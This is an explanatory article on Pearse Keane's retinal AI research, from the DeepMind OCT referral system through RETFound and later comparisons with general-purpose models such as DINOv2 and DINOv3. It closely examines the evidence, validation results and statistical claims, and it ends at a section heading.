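# Pearse Keane on foundation models and generalist AI in eye care

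## From a single-purpose scan reader to RETFound, 2016–2023

Pearse Keane is a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Professor of Artificial Medical Intelligence at University College London (UCL). He works on AI systems that read images of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In 2023 his group released RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. A foundation model is a large model, trained once on broad data, that its makers or others can then adapt to many tasks.

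Eye clinics take two main kinds of retinal image. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye that shows the optic nerve, the blood vessels and any bleeding. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) works rather like ultrasound but uses near-infrared light instead of sound. It measures reflections from the layers of tissue to build a three-dimensional scan, which doctors usually view as cross-sectional slices. Because blood vessels and nerve tissue are directly visible in the retina, researchers also search these images for signs of disease elsewhere in the body, such as heart failure or dementia. This field is called oculomics.

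### The DeepMind system

Keane came to AI through OCT. He had trained in Los Angeles with some of its inventors, and by 2015 Moorfields was taking about 1,000 OCT scans a day. In an interview for *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025), he recalled reading a magazine profile of the AI company Google DeepMind that summer and buying a month of premium LinkedIn to write to one of its founders. The collaboration began in 2016, and Moorfields shared about a million retinal images with the company.

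*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018), with Keane as a joint senior author, described a system of two neural networks used in sequence. The first turned a raw OCT scan into a map of 15 classes of tissue, disease signs and image faults. The team trained it on 877 scans, with about three of the 128 slices in each marked up by hand. The second network used the map to recommend one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only. The team trained it on 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients whose diagnoses they already knew.

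The team tested the system on 997 other patients, using their later medical records to determine the correct referral. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The system chose the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best specialists erred in 6.7% and 6.8%, which was not significantly different from the system, while the other six experts did significantly worse. Five of the eight matched the system once they could also see the fundus photograph and clinical notes. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

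Then the team tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's machine, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. They retrained the first network with 152 more hand-marked scans, after which the system made four mistakes in 116 patients (3.4%). De Fauw and colleagues concluded that their work "removes previous barriers to wider clinical use".

Other barriers remained, and six years on Keane told Jones that the algorithm was "still not in routine use". The published system was experimental code, which had to become a medical device before it could guide patient care. That meant rewriting and documenting the software, running studies in several regions and seeking clearance from regulators, who want evidence for every scanner model the maker names. A hospital is also badly placed to sell and support software, or to defend a lawsuit from a patient who goes blind in another country. Nobody had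 settled who would pay, either. Most of these barriers have nothing to do with accuracy, but one does. Keane called such systems "quite brittle", liable to fail on equipment they were not built for, much as the 2018 system had before its retraining.

Prospective evidence was also missing. The protocol of the HERMES trial, *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, described a tool that Moorfields used only for research and that researchers had tested only on past data. The trial's organisers planned to run it on new scans from optometrists' patients within 48 hours. UCLB's *AI eye imaging innovation could improve disease diagnosis* (2025) later announced the company Cascader, a venture of Moorfields, UCL and the scanner maker Topcon. Keane is its chief medical advisor, so he now has a professional stake in the outcome.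 At the launch, Moorfields still described the algorithms as "currently used for research purposes only". In The Ophthalmologist's *Pearse Keane* (2026), ten years after the collaboration began, he said that his team had since refined and validated the system and brought it "a step closer to patients".

### The cost of one model per task

The DeepMind system recognised diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina, on OCT scans. It could not interpret fundus photographs or predict strokes. To do either, a team had to start again with new images, new labels and a new model.

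Labels are hard to obtain because only people with clinical training can supply them. In *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a 2024 review with Keane as senior author, Chia, Antaki and colleagues attribute many of the difficulties of putting medical AI into practice to a shortage of diverse labelled data. A model trained on one hospital's patients and one manufacturer's cameras often does poorly with others, and for a rare disease there may never be enough labelled cases to train on. Unlabelled images, by contrast, accumulate quickly, and Moorfields acquired almost 1.5 million in 2022 alone.

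Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data by setting it a task whose answer is in the data, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. A foundation model is trained this way once, on a large dataset, and is then supposed to need only a few labelled examples for each new disease.

There are two common ways to adapt the model. Keane's group used fine-tuning, which continues the training on labelled examples of one task and adjusts all of the model's parameters. The other, linear probing, leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its features, the numbers the model computes from each image. Linear probing takes less computation and shows more directly what the model learned in its original training, because the model itself isn't trained any further.

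### How RETFound learned

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) used the same method to build two RETFound models, one for fundus photographs and one for OCT. Keane led the study with Yukun Zhou, a computer scientist at UCL.

The team started with a network that had already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes from about 1.4 million natural images in ImageNet, a standard public collection. They then trained it on about 1.6 million retinal images, using 904,170 fundus photographs for one model and 736,442 OCT images for the other. Roughly 90% of the photographs and 85% of the OCT images came from the records of 37,401 patients with diabetes whom Moorfields saw between 2000 and 2022. The rest came from public datasets. The team kept only the middle slices of the OCT scans, so RETFound was not trained on the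 full three-dimensional volumes that the DeepMind system used.

Both stages used masked autoencoding. The training program divides a fundus photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and hides 75% of them at random, leaving 49. A large network, the encoder, receives only those 49 and turns them into lists of 1,024 numbers. A smaller network, the decoder, uses the lists and blank placeholders for the 147 missing patches to predict the whole picture. The program compares the prediction with the original and adjusts both networks. For OCT, it hides 85% of the patches, leaving about 29.

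With so much of the image missing, copying the colour of the nearest visible patch into the gap restores little more than plain background. A vessel cut off at the edge of a patch has to continue at a plausible width and angle. The optic nerve has to sit in the right place relative to the vessels, and on OCT the layers have to be in the right order. To get these right, the encoder must learn the regularities of retinal anatomy. Zhou and colleagues showed that RETFound could reconstruct the optic nerve and large vessels on photographs, and the nerve fibre layer on OCT. Accurate reconstruction is only indirect evidence that the model will recognise disease.

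The retinal stage of training made 800 passes through the data and took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. The team then discarded the decoder. To adapt RETFound, a user attaches a small classifier to the encoder and fine-tunes both, which takes about 70 minutes per 1,000 images on one modest processor. The group published the model so that hospitals without the data or hardware for the original training could adapt it themselves.

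### What the 2023 tests found

The team compared RETFound with three models that had the same architecture but different training. One was trained on about 14 million labelled everyday images, one only on unlabelled everyday images, and one only on unlabelled retinal images. The team tested the models on 13 tasks, which included diagnosing and forecasting eye disease and predicting illness elsewhere in the body.

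The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose a model scores seven people for their risk of stroke. The three who later have a stroke scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four who don't scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each of the three with each of the four makes 12 pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four scores in the second group, the 0.6 is higher than three of them, and the 0.4 is higher than two. That makes 9 correct pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could overstate everyone's risk and keep the same AUROC.

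RETFound generally scored highest on eye disease. For grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, it scored 0.943, 0.822 and 0.884 on three public datasets, two from India and one from France. The group also tried external validation, which means testing a model on patients, devices or places not used in its training. After fine-tuning on one of the Indian datasets, RETFound scored 0.738 on the French one, compared with 0.884 after fine-tuning on French images, but it still beat the other models. Another task was to predict whether patients with wet age-related macular degeneration, a fast-moving cause of sight loss, in one eye would develop it in the other within a year. Using photographs, RETFound scored 0.862 and the runner-up 0.83.

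To test RETFound on illness elsewhere in the body, the group used AlzEye, a dataset that links the eye records of 353,157 people who attended Moorfields between 2008 and 2018 with their hospital admissions across England. The model used a fundus photograph to predict who would fall ill within three years. It scored 0.794 for heart failure, 0.754 for ischaemic stroke, 0.737 for heart attack and 0.669 for Parkinson's disease, beating the other three models on all four. These scores are modest. At the setting the paper reports for heart attack, the model correctly flagged 70% of the people who later had one and wrongly flagged 33% of those who did not.

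Age complicates the heart-attack result, since older people have both older-looking retinas and more heart attacks. When the comparison group was on average 5.3 years younger than the patients, a simple formula that used only age scored 0.63, beating both models trained only on everyday images. Zhou and colleagues then narrowed the age gap step by step, and RETFound's score held steady, so it was using something besides age.

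RETFound needed less labelled data than the comparison models. It predicted heart failure and heart attack better than they did with only 10% of the labelled training data. The reduction was smaller for diabetic retinopathy, where RETFound needed 45% of the labels on one dataset and 50% on another to match the other models. The group also checked the predictions of heart failure, heart attack and stroke separately for White, Asian and Black patients, and reported that RETFound still outperformed the other models. All of those patients had attended Moorfields, so the check does not show whether the result holds in other health systems.

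Some of the margins are less reliable than the paper's statistics suggest. The team computed its 95% interval for heart attack, 0.731 to 0.743, from five training runs with the data in a different order, all tested on the same patients. The interval therefore doesn't account for chance differences in which patients were in the test. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), with Keane as a joint senior author, later repeated the experiment on the same datasets in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific*. Their interval for nearly the same score runs from 0.663 to 0.805.

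### The fall on UK Biobank

AlzEye was home ground. Its patients came from the hospital that had supplied most of RETFound's training images, over overlapping years. For external validation the group used UK Biobank, a research cohort of about 500,000 UK residents aged 40 to 69, of whom 82,885 had had both kinds of retinal image taken. RETFound's AUROC for stroke dropped by 0.16 with fundus photographs and by 0.19 with OCT. The repeat by Hou and colleagues gives both ends of the fall for all three cardiovascular diseases:

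| Disease within three years | AlzEye (internal) | UK Biobank (external) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.796 | 0.674 | 0.122 |
| Heart attack | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.168 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the loss is larger than it looks. For stroke, RETFound's advantage over chance shrank from 0.254 to 0.086, about a third of what it had been, and the resulting score of 0.59 is too low to sort patients for treatment. The model kept a little under 60% of its advantage for heart failure and about 40% for heart attack.

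Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in age, ethnicity and cameras between the two groups. Participant selection also matters, since AlzEye consists of people with a reason to visit an eye hospital, while *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* lists healthy-volunteer selection and mainly European ancestry among the limits of UK Biobank data. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so it is hard to say which a better model could fix.

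RETFound still led in most of the UK Biobank tests, although on stroke the model trained only on retinal images did about as well. The 2023 results are therefore stronger evidence that RETFound outperformed the three alternatives its makers chose than that it was useful, because its predictions were weak outside Moorfields. Both groups lived in the UK, so its predictions of heart disease and stroke were untested in any other country.

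## What Keane and his co-authors argued in 2024

In 2024 Keane and his colleagues turned from RETFound to what foundation models in general could do for eye care. Chia and colleagues set out their case in the *British Journal of Ophthalmology* in June. In November *Foundation models in ophthalmology: opportunities and challenges* (Sevgi, Ruffell and colleagues, 2024) covered much of the same ground, with more on language models. A month later, in *A New Foundation Model for Multimodal Ophthalmic Images*, Chia, Zhou and Keane (2024) welcomed VisionFM, a rival to RETFound from Hong Kong and Beijing. All three papers have several authors, with Keane listed last, the position medical papers usually give to the senior author.

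### What the models might offer

Chia and colleagues expected much of the benefit to come from needing fewer labels. Besides RETFound, their main evidence was REMEDIS, which a Google group introduced in 2022. That group trained a network on 300 million labelled everyday images and then on unlabelled fundus photographs. In the second stage, the network learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, such as flipped or rotated ones, and dissimilar features to copies of different photographs. The group then adapted the model to predict macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, in a new population photographed with a different device. The adapted model needed 93% fewer labels than a conventionally trained one. This was only one retinal task, and Chia and colleagues cited RETFound's 13 tasks as evidence that the approach works more broadly.

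They reasoned that if a model needs few labels, doctors could have AI for rare diseases too. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tried this in the preprint *VisionFM*, adapting their model to recognise ocular albinism, an inherited lack of pigment in the eye. With one labelled example it scored an AUROC of 0.993, and with ten it classified every test image correctly. But the dataset contained only 18 albinism photographs, and a perfect score on 18 cases is statistically compatible with a model that misses nearly one case in five. A foundation model may reduce the number of labelled cases needed for training, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for testing, and for a rare disease those may be just as hard to find.

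Chia and colleagues also hoped that training on diverse images would improve results for ethnic minorities, and they cited RETFound's lead over other models among Moorfields' White, Asian and Black patients. That lead is limited support, because a model can do better than others in every group without narrowing the gap between groups. If a new model raises the score from 0.70 to 0.75 in one group and from 0.60 to 0.65 in another, the gap is unchanged. Diversity is also hard to measure. In the Moorfields diabetes records that supplied most of RETFound's training images, ethnicity was "other" or not stated for 62% of patients. Chia and colleagues conceded in the review that the risk of bias persists, and they backed STANDING Together, an initiative that sets standards for assessing diversity in health datasets.

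The largest claim was that ophthalmology could be an example for the rest of medicine. It has some support, since the first two autonomous AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration approved were for diabetic eye disease. But Sevgi and colleagues point out that radiologists write a report on each scan, while eye images usually have no formal report. According to both reviews, the most useful models will be multimodal, able to handle images and language together. Those models learn from images paired with text, so radiology looks better placed to set the example in this respect.

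### Why a good exam mark was not enough

Antaki, Milad and colleagues (2024), including Keane, gave the language model GPT-4 two sets of 260 multiple-choice questions from ophthalmology question banks. In their review, Chia and colleagues reported that it scored 72.9%, numerically above the historical average for human candidates. They were impressed, but wrote that "the real challenge lies in demonstrating their clinical usefulness". An exam question contains the relevant findings, usually in words, and lists the right answer among the options, whereas in a clinic somebody first has to find the signs in the eye.

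In *Vision-Language Models for Feature Detection of Macular Diseases on Optical Coherence Tomography*, Antaki, Chopra and Keane (2024) gave OCT images from 50 patients to Gemini Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts pictures and text. It recommended the right referral for 28 patients. It was too cautious for 10 and not cautious enough for 12, which is the more dangerous mistake. Its referral advice was consistent in 48 of the 50 cases, so a user who tested it by asking the same question twice would have been falsely reassured.

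Chia and colleagues also warned that a language model's score depends on how the prompt is worded and laid out, how recent the training data are, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The training data may contain nothing about a treatment approved last year, for example. A hospital that writes different prompts cannot assume it will get the published score.

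The share of correct answers is also not enough to judge a model. The review recommended a framework from Google researchers for also checking whether an answer contains wrong information, omits something important, agrees with the clinical consensus or is biased, and how likely and serious any harm would be. Suppose a patient asks about sudden flashes and floaters, and a model correctly explains that ageing of the gel inside the eye often causes them. If the answer leaves out retinal detachment, which needs urgent treatment, the patient may stay at home and lose sight.

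The 72.9% figure is now out of date. *Advances in the application of artificial intelligence in ophthalmic education* (2026) lists a study in which a later OpenAI model, o1, outperformed human test takers on board-style questions. The objection that exam marks don't prove usefulness applies to the higher score too.

Sevgi and colleagues looked at two models that had received some specialist training. Google adapted Med-Gemini from its Gemini models using medical text and images, including fundus photographs. According to the review, Med-Gemini outperformed the unadapted Gemini Ultra on several eye tasks but did not outperform a conventional supervised model at detecting the lesions of diabetic retinopathy. A clinic that only needs to detect these lesions would therefore not gain accuracy by choosing Med-Gemini.

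The other model, OphGLM, answers questions about fundus photographs and explains causes, symptoms and examinations. Its developers published sample dialogues but no formal measurements of the complete system, from photograph to final answer. Sample dialogues are weak evidence because developers can choose good ones. They also don't show how errors in reading the image affect the answer. If the image-reading part misses a haemorrhage, the language part can write a clear explanation of the wrong diagnosis.

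### VisionFM, before and after publication

In the same review, Sevgi and colleagues called VisionFM's results promising but asked for "rigorous validation". Its developers had so far described it only in a preprint. They had trained it on 3.4 million images from 560,457 people, about twice as many images as RETFound. The images were of eight kinds, including fundus photographs, OCT, ultrasound, photographs of the outside of the eye and MRI. About 162,500 were synthetic, made by a generative model to supplement the two scarcest kinds.

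The published figures were lower. The preprint reported an average AUROC of 0.993 for eight eye diseases across five kinds of image. Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Multimodal Multitask Vision Foundation Model*, reported 0.950 for what they describe in the same terms, which means ranking 5% of patient pairs wrongly instead of 0.7%. In the preprint, VisionFM also easily outperformed ophthalmologists with four to eight years' experience on a set of 90 images. The published paper describes its accuracy on fundus photographs as close to theirs.

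Some of the preprint's most striking results came from very small groups. The model detected brain tumours from fundus photographs with an AUROC of 0.982 in a group of 58 people. The result for predicting who would have glaucoma at their next visit came from 26 people, 13 of whom developed the disease. The reported score is consistent with a model that correctly identified 10 of those 13 and wrongly flagged 3 of the others. The developers drew these patients from a group of 407, of whom only 34 developed glaucoma. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 26 of those 34 and about 86 people who did not develop the disease, so fewer than one in four of the people it flagged would develop glaucoma.

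In their editorial, Chia, Zhou and Keane singled out VisionFM's flexible approach to multimodal training and its use for segmentation, which means outlining structures or lesions in an image. Their praise for its flexibility is partly fair, because VisionFM can diagnose from whichever kind of image a clinic has, which matters where there is only one machine. But *Multimodal foundation model and benchmark for comprehensive retinal OCT image analysis* (2025) objects that VisionFM, like RETFound, trains a separate encoder for each kind of image, and calls the result a "zoo" of unimodal models. VisionFM's encoders feed a shared classifier, but no encoder learns from seeing the same eye in both a photograph and a scan, so the model does not learn how different kinds of image relate.

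The preprint compared VisionFM with U-Net, an older standard network, on segmentation. It used the Dice score, which is 100% when the model's outline and the expert's match exactly and 0% when they do not overlap.

| Target | VisionFM | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels, fundus photographs | 81.75% | 81.50% |
| Lesions, fundus photographs | 42.07% | 26.87% |
| Retinal layers, OCT | 96.18% | 89.70% |
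| Lesions, OCT | 64.65% | 52.48% |

VisionFM improved most on lesions, which are what doctors look for, and barely improved on vessels. Its 42% overlap on lesions is still poor.

### Plenty of images, few words

Moorfields' 1.5 million new images a year are mostly unlabelled. Self-supervised learning can use them as they are, but a multimodal model also needs someone to write text describing each image. Chia and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the number of image-text pairs needed. Developers could join an existing image model to an existing language model and train the combination on a modest number of pairs, or they could take a multimodal model trained on everyday pictures and text and adapt it to medicine. They cited ELIXR, a system for chest X-rays that used the first approach and needed about a hundredth of the data that a comparable method used.

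Med-Gemini and OphGLM were both built from general-purpose models and trained on eye data only later. Sevgi and colleagues speculated that including eye images and text in the original training would give better results, and they cited RETFound as proof of the "substantial advantages" of specialist data. However, RETFound's developers had compared it with models of the same size and design, not with anything like Gemini, so it was still unclear whether specialist training would give an advantage over a much larger general-purpose model.

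No single hospital is likely to have enough varied data. Privacy law and hospital rules make it hard to pool patients' images, so both reviews recommended federated learning, in which the images stay at each hospital. In the usual version, a coordinating centre sends every hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images and returns only the changed parameters. The centre averages these, giving more weight to hospitals with more images, and sends out the updated model for another round.

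Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and after one round one parameter is 0.5 at the largest, 0.8 at the next and 0.2 at the smallest. The centre sets it to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.56. It does the same for every other parameter in each round until the model stops improving. The smallest hospital's value was by far the lowest but had little effect on the result, so if its patients differ from everyone else's, the shared model may still work badly for them.

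Sevgi and colleagues argued that federated learning would also ease the shortage of computing power by spreading the work among the partners. But this does not reduce the total work, and each hospital needs suitable processors and people to run them. In *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model*, Tham, Goh and colleagues (2025) recruited partners for a successor to RETFound and had to offer a separate route to those without the processors or the staff. Sevgi and colleagues acknowledged a larger gap, which was that researchers had trained conventional eye models this way across several centres but had done little research on whether it would work for foundation models.

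For hospitals without technical staff, the review suggested two platforms, FedEYE and Bitfount. In the 2023 RETFound paper, Keane had declared that he had consulted for Bitfount, DeepMind, Roche, Novartis and Apellis, and that he owned shares in Big Picture Medical. The review's declaration, however, reads "There are no conflicts of interest." The review should have disclosed Keane's work for Bitfount because it was relevant to a suggestion that hospitals use the company's platform, although the mention is brief, names an alternative and isn't needed for the argument. A year later, his declaration in Tham and colleagues listed Bitfount again, along with his part in founding Cascader, consulting for Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim, and advisory work for Topcon.

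### Open weights and the risk of leaks

Training a foundation model from scratch takes more computing power than most hospitals or universities can afford. Sevgi and colleagues observed that this pushes researchers towards general-purpose models that large companies have already trained, such as Gemini and GPT-4. They proposed that developers publish the weights (the parameters set by training) of specialist models, as Keane's group had done with RETFound, so that hospitals could adapt the models to their own patients. In the reviews, Keane and his co-authors saw this as a matter of fairness between rich and poor health systems as well as a way to speed up research.

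Chia and colleagues acknowledged that releasing models openly carries a privacy risk. Large models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them in their output, and attackers can try to extract sensitive information. A model trained on hospital records could therefore expose patient information. Open release makes the problem harder to fix, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Federated learning does not remove the risk either, since the parameters that hospitals exchange can contain traces of the images used in training.

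It is less clear how serious the risk is for retinal models. In the memorisation studies the review cites, researchers extracted training text from language models, which normally output text. RETFound's encoder outputs lists of numbers, so a user could not simply prompt it to reproduce a record. The review called open release "crucial" and said that developers must balance it against privacy, but it did not say how they should measure the risk or how much risk is acceptable.

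### What should come after RETFound

In both reviews, Keane and his co-authors wanted models to use more data about each patient. RETFound was trained on the middle slice of each OCT scan, so it can miss disease that lies to either side. Sevgi and colleagues expected a model trained on whole three-dimensional volumes to diagnose more accurately, but noted that hardly any such models existed to test this. Chia and colleagues wanted to add tests of visual function, health records, speech, text and genomic data.

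They also asked for models that express uncertainty when a case falls outside their training data. The AUROC does not measure whether a model does this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier will still produce a score for a blurred photograph or one from an unfamiliar camera. This matters particularly to regulators, because a model adaptable to almost any task has no obvious limit beyond which its makers can tell doctors not to trust it. The review added that such models should be able to cite medical evidence for their answers. Sevgi and colleagues described one way to do that, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up guidelines or papers and then bases its answer on them.

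Chia and colleagues' other demand was for scale, and their reasoning for it is weaker. They proposed more data and more parameters in the hope of "emergent abilities", skills that appear only once a model passes a certain size. Keane had been more definite when he spoke in Perth, Australia, in October 2023. According to mivision's *Heath Futures*, he expected a model trained on at least 20 million images to show "emerging capabilities" like those already known from other fields.

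The evidence for this came from language models, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to retinal imaging. Predicting the next word in large and varied text can require arithmetic, translation or knowledge of the law, whereas filling in missing parts of a retinal image requires knowledge of retinas. People can also discover unplanned skills in a language model by typing new requests, but RETFound takes no requests and needs labelled examples before it can do anything new. The 2023 study tested only one size of network, so it could not show what happens as the model grows. More images might well bring steady improvement, particularly on rare diseases and unfamiliar cameras, but that is a more modest prediction than the sudden appearance of a new ability.

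The same review warns that bias can increase as models grow, citing *Beyond the Imitation Game*, which again tested language models. The warning and the promised benefits of larger models both rest on findings from language models, so the review has little evidence for either if those findings don't apply to retinal models. Researchers can still pursue larger models and check them for bias, as the review recommends, but much depends on where the extra images come from. Twenty million images from one London hospital would make a dataset far larger than RETFound's but no more representative of patients elsewhere.

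## Tests of those arguments, 2025–2026

In 2024 Keane and his co-authors argued that foundation models need fewer labelled images and that training on specialist data gives an advantage over general-purpose models. Much of their evidence came from 2023 tests of RETFound against models with the same architecture. In 2025 researchers in Singapore and London compared RETFound with other kinds of model in three studies. Keane co-wrote all three with Yukun Zhou, who built RETFound with him, so none is an independent test. Even so, the results of the first two were partly unfavourable to RETFound.

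### Conventional models on eye disease

*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, January 2025) compared RETFound with three conventional networks. ResNet50 is an older design that medical AI teams often use as a baseline, ViT-Base is a smaller version of RETFound's architecture, and SwinV2 is a more recent design. All three had first learned to classify labelled everyday images, about 1.4 million for ResNet50 and 14 million for the other two.

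The team adapted each model to four eye tasks (visual impairment from disease, cataract, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma) and to detecting diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Most of the images came from a population study in Singapore. To see how much each model depended on labels, the team repeated the training with smaller and smaller sets, down to 100 images for most tasks.

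On the full datasets, the models performed about equally, with AUROCs of 0.914 to 0.965 for the conventional networks on the eye tasks and 0.938 to 0.966 for RETFound. RETFound was expected to do better when labels were scarce, and in some cases it did. With 500 or fewer training images, it graded diabetic retinopathy better than ResNet50 and ViT-Base, and with 400 or fewer it generally beat ResNet50 on glaucoma. But SwinV2 matched RETFound on both diseases. For cataract and visual impairment, all four models performed similarly even with 100 images.

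SwinV2 received slightly larger images than the other models, which may have helped it. Still, its results suggest that RETFound led in 2023 partly because none of the models it was compared with had SwinV2's design.

RETFound did better at detecting diseases outside the eye, but only when labels were scarce. With 100 training images, it scored 0.648 for diabetes, 0.705 for high blood pressure and 0.822 for kidney disease, against 0.580, 0.648 and 0.778 for SwinV2. It had no clear advantage on the full datasets. These tasks also involved detecting diseases patients already had, which is easier to do with a blood test or blood pressure cuff than with a model that scores 0.65 or 0.70.

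The models were also less accurate outside Singapore. For high blood pressure, the versions of RETFound trained on 400 or fewer images scored 0.730 to 0.740 in another Singapore study but only 0.599 to 0.622 in UK Biobank. Yew and colleagues had expected RETFound to perform better than conventional models when the population changed, but concluded that it still fell short.

### DINOv2 against RETFound

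A month later Hou and colleagues tested RETFound against DINOv2, a general-purpose model that Meta trained on 142 million everyday images. Both models learned without labels, but RETFound learned by redrawing missing pixels, while DINOv2 learned by comparing different crops of the same picture. Two versions of the DINOv2 network, called the student and the teacher, receive different crops. Training adjusts the student until its features match the teacher's, and updates the teacher as a running average of the student. The features therefore have to capture what the crops have in common, and can leave out fine texture and noise that a masked autoencoder like RETFound has to reproduce.

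The team tried three sizes of DINOv2, the largest with the same number of parameters as RETFound, and fine-tuned them by RETFound's own procedure.

| Task | RETFound | DINOv2 | DINOv2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, APTOS-2019 (India) | 0.944 | 0.952 | Large |
| Diabetic retinopathy, MESSIDOR-2 (France) | 0.883 | 0.906 | Large |
| Diabetic retinopathy, IDRiD (India) | 0.823 | 0.850 | Large |
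| Glaucoma, Glaucoma Fundus (South Korea) | 0.940 | 0.958 | Base |
| Several eye diseases, Retina | 0.846 | 0.892 | Large |
| Heart failure, AlzEye | 0.796 | 0.771 | Base |
| Heart attack, AlzEye | 0.732 | 0.711 | Large |
| Ischaemic stroke, AlzEye | 0.754 | 0.714 | Base |

DINOv2 and RETFound performed about equally well on two further eye datasets. DINOv2's lead sometimes grew when the test images came from different patients and cameras. After fine-tuning on APTOS-2019, DINOv2-Large scored 0.817 on the French photographs and RETFound scored 0.725, although DINOv2 did not score higher in every test of this kind. DINOv2 also generally performed better with fewer labels on diabetic retinopathy and the mixed eye diseases, even though learning from few labels was supposed to be RETFound's strength. RETFound kept that advantage for heart disease and stroke.

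The reported P values, most of them below 0.001, make these differences look more certain than they are. Hou and colleagues resampled the test data 100 times and ran a t-test that treated each resulting score as a separate observation. Resampling more often would lower the P value even with the same patients. For heart attack, the intervals for the two models (0.663 to 0.805 and 0.638 to 0.784) largely overlap.

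RETFound's lead on heart disease and stroke is more convincing because it appeared again in UK Biobank for all three diseases. For heart failure, RETFound scored 0.674 there and the best DINOv2 model scored 0.623. Hou and colleagues suggest that filling in masked retinal images taught RETFound the fine pattern of the blood vessels. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also measured calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk develop the disease. For stroke, RETFound's predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.212). DINOv2-Base had an error of 0.024, but it ranked patients less well. To tell a patient their risk of stroke, a doctor needs a model that ranks patients well and is also well calibrated, and neither model met both requirements.

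### Retinal training on top of a general-purpose model

The February study compared models that differed in both their training images and their training method. In September, Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues (2025), with Keane as last author, partly separated these factors in *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics*. They tested a new version of RETFound, RETFound-DINOv2, which started as DINOv2-large and was then trained on about 904,000 retinal images from AlzEye. RETFound-MAE was trained on the same images using the original masked autoencoding method. The general-purpose models now included DINOv3, which Meta had trained on about 1.7 billion everyday images.

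Six of the ten tasks used public eye datasets. The other four were to predict heart failure, heart attack, stroke and Parkinson's disease using AlzEye data. The team tried four sizes of DINOv2 and five of DINOv3, and entered the best of each in the final comparison. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last column covers only the four AlzEye tasks.

| Model | Trained on retinal images | All labels | 10% of labels | UK Biobank |
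|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound-DINOv2 | Yes | 0.830 | 0.720 | 0.599 |
| DINOv3-large | No | 0.816 | 0.728 | 0.549 |
| RETFound-MAE | Yes | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.571 |
| DINOv2-giant | No | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.560 |

With all the labels, the original RETFound method fell slightly behind a general-purpose model with no specific retinal training. Retinal training was still useful, because the model that combined it with DINOv2 came first. This supports a weaker form of the 2024 claim about specialist data, in which specialist training builds on a general-purpose model. Nobody had yet added retinal training to DINOv3, which was only weeks old, so the study does not show how well the combination could perform.

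The lead of 0.014 is small. Out of 1,000 pairs of patients, RETFound-DINOv2 would rank 830 correctly on average and DINOv3-large 816.

The result also depends on the fine-tuning settings. The natural way to measure the value of retinal training is to compare RETFound-DINOv2 with DINOv2-large, the model it started from, which averaged 0.731. But DINOv2-large had beaten the original RETFound on most of the eye datasets in February, and nine of the ten tasks were the same in both studies. The September team fine-tuned for half as many passes through the data and used a different learning rate. The largest DINOv3 model they tested also averaged 0.605, while the smallest averaged 0.801. Zhou and colleagues did not investigate why. The settings may have suited some models badly, in which case better settings could change the order. Linear probing is less exposed to this problem because it leaves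 the model unchanged, and RETFound-DINOv2 led there too, with 0.787 against 0.761 for the lowest of the four.

With a tenth of the labels, DINOv3-large was slightly ahead. Based on the averages in the table, the models kept 87% to 89% of their performance, not over 90% as the September paper states. RETFound-DINOv2's advantage over guessing fell further, by a third, from 0.330 to 0.220.

AlzEye supplied both the retinal training images and the patients for four of the ten tasks. The group set aside some AlzEye data for testing when it built the two RETFound models, but the main text of the comparison does not make clear whether the test patients came only from that data. The retinal training used no diagnoses, so any overlap between training and test patients would not have revealed the correct answers, but it could still have made the test images more similar to the RETFound models' training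 data than to that of the other models.

UK Biobank avoids that problem, and RETFound-DINOv2 led there by a wider margin. But its score of 0.599 means it would rank about 599 of 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 500 by chance, which is too weak to guide treatment. Training on retinal images gave the RETFound models a lead over their rivals but did not solve RETFound's old problem with patients outside Moorfields.

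The comparisons also leave out most other retina-specific models, including RETFound-Green, which *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2024) presented as a cheaper alternative.

### A randomised trial of EyeFM

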